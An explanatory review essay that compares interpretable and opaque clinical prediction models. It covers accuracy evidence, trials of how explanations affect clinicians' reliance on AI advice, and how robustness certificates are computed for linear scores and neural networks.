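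Hu (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cites a 2019 analysis that found no AUROC benefit from machine learning over logistic regression in 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Shamsutdinova, Stamate and Stahl (2025), in *Balancing accuracy and Interpretability*, similarly found that random forests and neural networks gained very little accuracy over the Cox model when predicting how long patients survive from tabular clinical data. The Cox model is a weighted sum that doctors have used for decades. The opaque models were more accurate in simulated data with curved effects or interactions between inputs, once they had at least 500 patients.

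Hu explains that clinical tables often favour simple models because they tend to have few patients, a handful of well-chosen inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, while errors or missing values obscure any complicated patterns. A flexible model may then fit the noise. A study Hu cites found that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression to perform stably. For a hospital predicting a rare complication, the simpler model could therefore be more accurate.

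### Results cluster by research paper

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tested GAMs and neural networks on the same real data. The papers covered 430 datasets, only 25 of them in health. They reported the network as better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM as better on 19%, and a tie on 9%, with no clear verdict on the rest.

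Because verdicts depend on what each author counts as a win, the reviewers also compared the reported scores. For AUROC they used

log( (1 − AUROC of the GAM) / (1 − AUROC of the network) )

The comparison subtracts each model's AUROC from 1, then takes the log of the GAM's result divided by the neural network's. A GAM at 0.80 and a network at 0.84 give log(0.20 / 0.16), or about 0.22. Positive values favour the network and negative values favour the GAM. Across the 111 datasets with AUROCs, the values scattered around zero, and neither model consistently did better. Networks had a slight advantage on large datasets in older papers, but it was no longer statistically significant by 2015. GAMs had an advantage on small datasets, which disappeared after 2017.

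Doohan and colleagues divided the variation in this measure into differences between papers (1.06) and differences between datasets within a paper (0.03), so differences between papers account for 97% of the total. If a network beat the GAM on one dataset in a paper, it would very probably beat it on that paper's other datasets too.

The review doesn't establish that the winner depends on who ran the comparison. A research team may put more effort into tuning its favourite model, but it may also choose several similar datasets that really do suit one kind of model. Most papers reported too little about tuning and data preparation for the reviewers to tell these explanations apart. Only 35% of the datasets came with enough detail to work out the size of the network.

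The networks were also small by current standards. Where papers gave the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had only one. The typical dataset had 1,400 rows and seven inputs. The review is therefore good evidence about small tabular datasets, which many hospitals have, but poor evidence about large networks trained on millions of records.

### The choice of interpretable model matters more

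Interpretable models vary widely in quality. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) predicts the length of 21,023 intensive-care stays from 217 inputs. It measures accuracy by R², the share of the variation in length of stay that a model accounts for on new patients.

| Model | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Linear regression that drops weak inputs (LASSO) | 0.19 |
| Single decision tree | 0.21 |
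| Ten decision rules extracted from a tree ensemble | 0.31 |
| Gradient boosting with 1,000 small trees (opaque) | 0.32 |

The ten-rule model gives up only 0.01 in accuracy, but a researcher who tried only the first two models would report that interpretability means losing more than a third of the achievable accuracy. Someone has to find good rules, though, and the method here does so by training a complicated ensemble and then selecting rules from it. All four models also leave most of the variation unexplained, so a hospital shouldn't plan its beds around any one patient's prediction.

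Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on a much larger scale, using 216 real datasets. The task was to predict a number, such as length of stay, in 137 datasets and a yes-or-no outcome, such as death, in the other 79. The EBM ranked highest overall at predicting numbers, followed closely by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Each method had weaknesses.

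| Method | Where it did badly |
| --- | --- |
| Linear regression | Curved relationships |
| Decision tree, at most six levels deep | Relationships close to a straight line |
| Nearest neighbours (predicts from the most similar past cases) | Many inputs and few rows |
| Symbolic regression | Large datasets, where its formulas stayed too short |
| EBM | Many inputs and few rows, though it still ranked well overall |
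| Naive Bayes (treats each input as separate evidence) | Most yes-or-no tasks |

The ranking of methods was much less clear on yes-or-no tasks, which matter most for risk scores. The EBM had a small lead, Naive Bayes was clearly worst, and the other methods overlapped. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best method from features of the dataset, such as its size or how common the outcome was, and largely failed. A developer of a sepsis score therefore has to try several interpretable models.

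One method looks for the best possible small decision tree instead of growing a tree one split at a time. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate, and they took about 100 times as long to train. The extra computing happens only once, before anyone uses the model, and every doctor who reads the tree benefits from its smaller size.

### What an AUROC gap means for patients

Whether an AUROC difference of 0.009 is negligible depends on how many patients it affects. Of 10,000 people like those in the heart survey, 568 would have had a heart attack. At the threshold Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, the EBM had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 67.9%, so it would miss 86 of the 568 and falsely flag about 3,028 of the others. XGBoost, which had the same AUROC, would miss 87 and falsely flag the same number.

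To see the effect of a real gap, suppose the interpretable model has an AUROC of 0.843 and an opaque rival has a higher one. The calculation needs three assumptions:

- Each clinic sets its threshold so that the model flags the 3,500 people with the highest scores, because that is how many it can examine.
- The scores of people with and without a past heart attack follow two bell curves of equal width.
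- A better model moves the two curves further apart and changes nothing else.

| AUROC gap | Where a gap of this size occurred | Extra patients missed per 10,000 | Extra patients falsely flagged per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | EBM against the best opaque model, heart survey | 1 | 1 |
| 0.009 | Largest loss in the intensive-care study | 7 | 7 |
| 0.020 | Edge of the usual range in the TabPFN study | 16 | 16 |

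The last two columns match because both models flag 3,500 people, so for every patient the interpretable model misses beyond those the opaque one misses, it flags one more person without the condition. The numbers are approximate. The bell curves imply that the EBM would miss 96 patients at this threshold, but its measured sensitivity implies 86.

A clinic might instead require each model to find 85% of cases, however many false alarms that causes. With a gap of 0.009, the interpretable model then misses no more patients than the other model, but it falsely flags about 190 more people per 10,000. That may be acceptable if the people flagged get a cheap blood test, but it would be a serious drawback if they get an invasive test.

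Seven extra missed patients in 10,000 matter, and London's objection applies to them. A national programme that screened ten million people would miss 7,000 more. But other decisions besides the choice of model also affect who gets missed. In the heart survey, with a single threshold for everyone, the EBM missed 24.6% of the women who had had heart attacks and only 11.0% of the men. XGBoost had a gap of almost the same size.

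Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced this difference to about one percentage point by editing the EBM's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for both models, so the repair didn't require an interpretable model. The EBM did show why deleting sex from the model left much of the difference. It had learned different effects of age, general health and smoking for men and women, and other inputs carried much of the same information as sex.

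A hospital may also accept a small loss of accuracy for practical reasons. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) compares a readable score for the risk of falls in hospital with XGBoost. A hospital needs specialists to install and maintain XGBoost, whereas the readable score fits how staff already assess patients. An interpretable model can also be faster. On the heart survey, the EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

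### Images

A GAM needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as a patient's age. The brightness of a single pixel in a chest X-ray means little on its own, because the same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on the lung in another. A GAM that fitted a curve to each pixel would be unreadable and inaccurate. Hu describes machine learning as clearly superior on medical images, and Shamsutdinova and colleagues found that opaque survival models beat the Cox model on imaging data, although these models gained little on ordinary clinical tables.

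The realistic alternative for images is a neural network with a readable final stage. One design is the *prototype network*, which Rudin recommends. For a mammogram, it would work like this:

1. The early layers divide the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers.
2. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes for each diagnosis and ties each one to a patch from a real training image, such as a mass with a spiky edge.
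3. For a new mammogram, the network finds the patch closest to each prototype and gives the match a similarity score.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to the spiky mass, which has a weight of 2, and 0.2 to a smooth mass, which has a weight of −1, the total is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 in favour of cancer. A radiologist can look at both training patches and object that the new mass isn't spiky. Accuracy may suffer when a diagnosis depends on something no single patch contains, such as a difference between the left and right breast.

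A *concept bottleneck model* makes the network answer questions that doctors already use:

1. Doctors label the training images with concepts. For skin lesions, these could be an irregular border, several colours and an asymmetric shape.
2. A network learns to predict each concept from the image.
3. A simple model, such as logistic regression, predicts the diagnosis from the concepts alone.

If the network wrongly reports an irregular border, a dermatologist can change that answer and see the new diagnosis at once. But nothing outside the list of concepts can affect the diagnosis. If 100 lesions have the same three answers and 60 of them are melanomas, the final model has to give all 100 a risk of 60%. An ordinary network could distinguish some of the melanomas from the other lesions by a sign that isn't on the list, such as a blue-white haze over part of the lesion.

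Developers can recover some of this loss by adding concepts, but doctors then have more labelling to do. Developers can also let the network pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. This often improves accuracy, but for a questionable reason. A probability of 0.83 for "irregular border" can also reflect other things in the image, so the final model may be using information unrelated to borders, even though the dermatologist would see only the word "border".

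Rudin and Guo report good results for prototype networks and a related EEG model, which suggest that a large loss of accuracy is avoidable for some tasks. These results are weaker evidence than the comparisons on tabular data, because the people who design a network usually also choose its test data and decide how thoroughly to tune the models it is compared with. A hospital choosing between a prototype network and an opaque one for mammograms should ask for both models' results on the same women, including women from clinics that supplied no training images.

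Even if these networks were equally accurate, they would be only partly interpretable, because the layers that measure similarity or detect a concept remain a black box.

### Text and mixed records

Doctors record much of what they know about a patient in notes. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2024) compared language models with conventional models on notes and on structured records, which are tables of measurements over time. A later update added models released up to early 2025. The language models received instructions but no training on the task. The table shows the best AUROC in each group on records from one US hospital database.

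| Task | Language model without task training | Model trained on the full dataset | Decision tree trained on the full dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, from notes | 0.976 | 0.915 | Not tested |
| Readmission, from notes | 0.876 | 0.760 | Not tested |
| Death, from structured records | 0.860 | 0.943 | 0.518 |
| Readmission, from structured records | 0.739 | 0.825 | 0.516 |

For the notes, the middle column gives the best of the BERT models, which are older, smaller language models that the researchers had trained on the task. For the structured records, it gives the best neural network designed for sequences of measurements. The newer language models were clearly better on notes and clearly worse on structured records.

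Language models compared better with conventional models when training data were scarce. The best conventional model trained on only ten patients scored 0.800 at predicting deaths from structured records, below the 0.860 of a language model that had seen no labelled patients. Language models could therefore be useful for a new disease. Ten patients is an extreme case, though, and few hospitals would trust any model trained on so few.

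The language models' high scores on notes may partly reflect the judgement of the doctors who wrote them. If a note from late in the admission records that the team has stopped active treatment, predicting death from it is easy. Extracting the doctors' judgement in this way is useful for sorting records but adds little at the bedside.

The only interpretable model in the benchmark was the decision tree. Its scores are barely better than chance, but they are weak evidence that interpretable models fail on structured records. The tree did better after training on ten patients (0.595 for deaths) than on the full dataset, which suggests it overfitted or had poor settings. Even XGBoost reached only 0.646 on the same task. The sequence networks probably did much better because they could use changes in measurements over time, while the tree-based models may have received the same information in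 a form that didn't suit them. An EBM with inputs such as "rise in lactate over six hours" would be a fairer comparison.

Open-ended diagnosis, where the model reads whatever the doctor has written and may name any disease, is harder for interpretable models. A GAM, a point score or a small tree needs a fixed list of inputs and a fixed question. *Interpretable Machine Learning* notes that GAMs don't naturally handle even a choice among several categories, and Billa and colleagues restricted their benchmark to two-way choices partly because some interpretable methods can't do more. None of the interpretable models compared on tabular data rivals a language model for this task.

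Developers could instead have a language model read the notes and fill in a table, then have a GAM calculate the risk from that table. A doctor could compare each entry with the notes and check the GAM's sum. But this design covers only the diseases and findings that someone has listed in advance, and any mistakes the language model makes in reading the notes carry over into the risk calculation. A language model's own written reasoning can't replace these checks, because it is another output of the model and a reader can't verify that it matches the model's actual calculation.

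### What distorts the comparisons

The choice of inputs can affect accuracy far more than the choice of model. In the heart survey, two of the 39 inputs, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest CT scan, were largely consequences of heart disease. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, which is fifty times the gap between the EBM and the best opaque model. If one study gives these inputs to a neural network and another withholds them from a GAM, the difference between the published AUROCs would not measure how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. Bin Tareaf and colleagues call using such inputs target leakage, and they think it explains why so many models trained on this survey reach an AUROC of about 0.89.

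How inputs are prepared can bias a comparison for or against interpretable models. Logistic regression can handle potassium well only if someone splits it into two inputs, as described earlier, so a study that gives every model the raw potassium level understates how well logistic regression can do. A comparison favours the interpretable model when experts do the difficult work first, as they do for the EEG score, because an opaque network that reads the raw EEG has a much harder task.

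Unequal tuning is hard to detect from the outside. An earlier study by the inventors of IGANN, a kind of GAM built from small neural networks, found that it could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the reverse and traced the difference to a setting in the earlier study that kept the EBM from modeling pairs of inputs, one of its main strengths. Tuning can also be unequal when the developers of an opaque model include a logistic regression as a token comparison. Hu reports that more than half of the studies in the 2019 review didn't clearly describe how they had tuned their models.

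A comparison of AUROCs can also hide differences in calibration. Most of the conventional models in the heart survey, including the EBM, gave badly inflated risks at first, with average errors of 23 to 29 percentage points. The researchers had weighted heart-attack cases more heavily when training these models because such cases are rare. The two pretrained networks had no such weighting, and their errors were about one point, so these figures alone don't show that the networks were better models. After the researchers remapped every model's outputs, all the errors fell to half a point or less, and the AUROCs stayed the same. According to Hu, 56 of the 71 studies in the 2019 review didn't report calibration.

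Most measured gaps in accuracy mean little because the test sets are small. With 1,000 test patients, 100 of whom die, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 either way, by a standard formula. Testing both models on the same patients narrows the margin for the difference between them, because a hard case tends to be hard for both, but a loss of 0.009 would still be hard to distinguish from none in a study of this size. Many clinical studies are much smaller. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI for abnormal muscle tightness after a stroke or similar injury, and 16 of them had fewer than 60 participants. If a model is right for 54 of 60 patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 80% to 95%.

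None of those 22 studies tested its model on patients from elsewhere, and Cao and colleagues rated all of them at high risk of bias. Without such a test, a model that has learned patterns specific to one hospital looks as good as one that has learned the disease. The heart survey provides better evidence. The researchers applied their frozen models to 430,755 people from the following year, and the AUROCs changed by less than 0.002. But the second year used the same survey in the same country, so this shows stability over time but not across hospitals.

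Billa and colleagues simulated a harsher change by testing models on data in which the outcome was more or less common than in training, or fell in a range missing from the training data. When the task was to predict a number, the EBM and symbolic regression stayed among the best performers, while decision trees fell behind. Real hospitals also differ in other ways, such as which tests doctors order and how staff record the results. An opaque model can learn more of these local habits, but a GAM will also learn them if they appear in its input variables, as happened with the asthma curve. To find out which model loses more accuracy at new hospitals, researchers would have to test both at the same ones.

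## Whether clinicians catch more errors with interpretable models

A hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy if a readable model helps people catch mistakes they would miss in an opaque one. Whether it helps may depend on who is reading it. A developer can spend weeks on a model before anyone uses it, plotting every curve and comparing it with the data. A hospital committee deciding whether to approve the model may have an afternoon and the vendor's documents. A clinician has minutes per patient and usually looks at one prediction, not the whole model. Researchers found the asthma error by examining whole models, so it is evidence about what developers can catch. Most experiments have tested clinicians or students, and nearly all of those experiments used post hoc explanations.

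*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct AI advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is *over-reliance*, and overriding correct advice is *under-reliance*. An explanation that only makes people follow the AI more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct advice, people have to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

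### A readable model of apartment prices

The most direct test of a readable model comes from outside medicine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw a black box. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

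In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw the eight-input black box, even though participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups departed from the model by similar amounts, but those who saw the formula estimated the actual price less accurately. A second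 experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is the cause, since people busy with the coefficients may not notice that the apartment is odd. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 participants, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms largely removed it.

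The model in these experiments was about as readable as a model can be, and its fault was visible. However, the participants were not property experts, and a cardiologist reading a heart-risk score might do better. The results make it hard to assume that readability alone will help clinicians, though they don't show that it harms them. A hospital could also add a warning message to an opaque model just as easily.

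### Clinicians and a biased X-ray model

The best-known experiment on clinicians tested heat maps on chest X-rays. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues showed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. For some patients, the researchers used a deliberately biased model.

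Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI, and an ordinary model with explanations raised this by 4.4 percentage points. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a biased model lowered accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations to the biased model brought accuracy to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw bone highlighted when the question was about the lungs had a reason to distrust the prediction, but the explanations didn't restore the group's accuracy. In an accompanying editorial, Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure on a real ward would probably make such errors worse.

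This is evidence against relying on heat maps, which Rudin also opposes, but it provides little evidence about interpretable models. A GAM could have shown a similar bias as a curve in which the predicted risk of pneumonia rises sharply after age 80, and a number attached to age is easier to question than a bright patch on a heat map. But pneumonia is common in old age, so clinicians might have found the curve reasonable.

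### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Trials from 2025 and 2026 have tested separately how explanations affect accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 15 diagnoses each, with incentives for accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, a pattern that holds across versions of the paper although the exact figures differ. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

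*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of presenting AI advice. In the first study, 623 lay people judged whether photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the advice.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
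| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations produced the highest accuracy overall but the lowest when the AI was wrong, a drawback that would be hidden in a study reporting only overall accuracy. Compared with a bare answer, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they help only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. They would do harm for any group of patients on whom the AI is right less often than that, such as those with a rare disease.

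In the second study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions from photographs. AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 points, and wrong advice barely affected it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it.

That conclusion may be too generous. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. These figures would not show a doctor replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence for the value of expertise. Zewe also reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone, but in the preprint the 8.1-point gap between a bare prediction and a written explanation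 was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

Other doctors have been less resistant to AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% with a language model. Supporting citations seemed to make them much more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When only the model was right, physicians adopted its answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When only the physician was right, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways too. A citation doesn't explain how the model works, but a busy doctor can take it as grounds for agreeing without checking.

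Doctors who agree with wrong AI advice are not always over-relying on it, because a case that misleads the AI can mislead a doctor too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) measured this by generating AI suggestions in every consultation but showing them to only some physicians. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, compared with 19 of 47 for those who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the second group, all 29 errors would have been attributed to the AI.

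### Trials in which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Radiologists who received a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

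Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its mistakes, but their figures only weakly support this. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a brief explanation. They also accepted correct diagnoses that came with faulty step-by-step explanations 94.0% of the time, which suggests many weren't checking the steps.

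Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the brief answer. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they included only cases where all versions of the advice were right or all were wrong, though this left fewer cases to compare. The clearest result is that radiologists shown a third format, a ranked list of five diagnoses, adopted its first answer 80.0% of the time when both that answer and its justification were wrong.

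*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a trial by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than the AI's output alone. Heat maps may suit this task because they mark a place on the X-ray that a radiologist can check for a lesion. The paper concedes that heat maps may not reveal when a model relies on the wrong features.

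Other results are weaker. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the further gain from explanations was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

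Even where explanations improve decisions overall, people may not be catching more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, adding both explanations and more detailed advice raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% that people would have scored by always following the AI. They followed the advice more often but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

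### Training and the order of advice

Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably help them catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Experience with a faulty system may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that when feedback from a series of fictitious patients contradicted an AI's classification of them, physicians struggled to learn from it.

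Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. Xu and colleagues classified participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But the order did not significantly affect final accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones did little. Early advice probably influences doctors more, which is good for patients only if the advice is right.

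Clinicians can also use advice without accepting or rejecting it outright. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that clinicians who saw a recommended treatment adapted it and made better decisions than if they had always followed it. Other ways of presenting the advice brought no benefit when the advice was imperfect.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The system displays changing risk predictions in charts that users can inspect, along with recommendations from a language model. Experienced clinicians used it to challenge the AI's logic, while junior clinicians used it to organise their own analysis. The study is too small to establish that either group would catch more errors with AICare.

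### What developers and committees can find

Advocates of interpretable models can accept most of these results. They reply that the main benefit comes before deployment, when experts inspect the whole model and repair its faults. The clinician then gets a safer model and doesn't have to detect those faults at the bedside.

The asthma case supports this reply, as does Caruana's report of faults in every medical dataset he and others examined. The apartment experiments unexpectedly support it too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that the model would price badly, and found them by reading its coefficients and noticing that the value of a bathroom was too high. They say that a black box would have made detailed debugging harder. Their participants could see the same coefficients, but their job was to price one apartment after another.

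This evidence consists of successes that researchers chose to report, often about models they had built. It has no comparison group and doesn't record how many faults they missed or how often an expert "corrected" a pattern that was true. Teams with opaque models can also catch errors, as happened with Zech's pneumonia network.

There is much less evidence about hospital committees. They could at least ask whether anyone has tested a model's explanations on clinicians, though often no one will have. In *Clinical XAI*, Mesinovic and Zhu (2026) reviewed 97 studies of explanations for clinical models and found that only a minority reported validation involving clinicians. They propose expert review and a check against medical knowledge as a minimum, followed by tests of how the explanations affect decisions, and then outcomes.

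Expert review can be too easy to pass, because a committee that expects sensible curves may find a plausible explanation for any curve. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, recommend blinded review with negative controls. In one of their examples, biologists assessed gene interactions that an algorithm had linked to a heart disease, mixed with lower-ranked and random ones. A hospital could similarly mix a few altered curves with a GAM's real ones, such as a curve in which kidney failure lowers the risk of death. If the committee approves the altered curves, its approval of the real ones is weak evidence that they are correct. The test seems worth running, since the clinicians in the prostate study couldn't tell a constrained model from an unconstrained one by looking at charts for individual patients.

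### A trial that could settle the question

None of these experiments compares what experts find in a readable model with what they find in an opaque one. A trial could do this with patient records that contain planted faults, such as a group of patients whose low death rate depends on intensive treatment. Researchers would train a GAM and an opaque model of equal accuracy on the same records, then randomly assign one of the models to each team of a doctor and a data scientist. Each team would have two days to find the faults.

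Teams with the opaque model should have the best available tools, including SHAP and tests on altered inputs and subgroups, because competent developers would use them. Some teams in each group should get a model without planted faults, to measure false alarms. If 40% of teams would find a fault in the opaque model and 60% would find it in the GAM, the trial would need about 95 teams with a faulty model in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospital committees could take part in a shorter version, in which they would have an afternoon and the vendor's documents.

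A second trial could then give clinicians the GAM in four versions: repaired or unrepaired, with its calculation visible or hidden. If the advocates' reply is right, the repair will prevent most of the harm, and showing the calculation will add little. If clinicians who see the calculation override more of the unrepaired model's mistakes without rejecting more of its good advice, readable models help clinicians in a way that the apartment experiments didn't find. But if teams in the first trial find as many faults in the opaque model as in the GAM, hospitals will have much less reason to give up any accuracy for readability.

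## How robustness certificates are computed and what they cost

A robustness certificate establishes, for one input at a time, whether a small change in a patient's data would change the model's answer. A doctor can't establish this just by seeing where a risk curve is steep. For a simple score, anyone with a calculator can compute a certificate. For a neural network, it takes a long search, a specially designed network or many runs of the model, and networks with good certificates are usually less accurate than ordinary ones.

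### Linear scores and other readable models

Suppose a score multiplies two standardised laboratory values by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. One patient's total is 0.5 above the threshold, and this distance is the *margin*. The certified radius is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector:

radius = 0.5 / √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5

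Lowering the first value by 0.3 and the second by 0.4 confirms this. The size of this change is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and it lowers the total by 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, which puts the patient exactly on the threshold. No smaller change can reach the threshold, because this one moves the patient straight towards the boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the general formula for the radius, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w·x + b is the margin and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The certificate is exact because some change just beyond the radius always flips the answer.

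This radius limits the overall size of the change, measured by the ℓ2 norm. Many certificates instead use the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every input move by up to ε at once. In the example, both values could then fall by ε, lowering the total by 1.4ε. The alarm is therefore certain to stay on only while ε is below 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.36. A certified radius means little unless its publisher states the norm and units.

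Logistic regression is as easy to certify as a linear classifier, because a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on the weighted sum. A GAM without pairwise terms is almost as easy if each input can move by up to ε. Since each curve depends on only one input, all the curves can reach their lowest values together, and the sum of those values within the permitted range is the exact worst case. For a small decision tree, it's enough to list the branches that the patient's altered inputs could reach.

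This shortcut doesn't work for an XGBoost model with hundreds of trees, because the input change that lowers one tree's output most may raise another's. Small, readable models are therefore often easier to verify, even when the certified radius is tiny, as it is near the lactate cutoff described earlier.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

An input to a neural network affects the output through many units, each of which may be switched on or off. *Bound propagation* starts with the range of permitted inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could produce. If the final range lies entirely on one side of the decision threshold, no permitted input can change the answer.

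A hypothetical nodule detector has two ReLU units. Its input *x* is the percentage by which the brightness of one patch of a CT scan has changed, and it reports a nodule while its score is above zero:

score = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The question is whether the score stays above zero for every x from −1 to 1.

1. The first unit receives x, which is between −1 and 1, so it outputs a number between 0 and 1.
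2. The second unit receives −x, which is also between −1 and 1, so it too outputs a number between 0 and 1.
3. The score is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

This lower bound is negative, so the calculation gives no certificate. But the score could reach −0.5 only if the patch became 1% brighter and 1% darker at the same time. The true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too low because the calculation treats the two units separately, although they share an input.

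*Branch and bound* solves this by dividing the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero and the score is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs zero and the score is again at least 0.5. The two cases cover the whole range, so the answer is certified. If one case had failed, the program could have divided it again, or it might have found a value of x that changes the answer, which would rule out a certificate.

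The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which bounds each unit's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs at most (1 + x)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the score is at least 0.5, and the program doesn't need to consider separate cases in this example.

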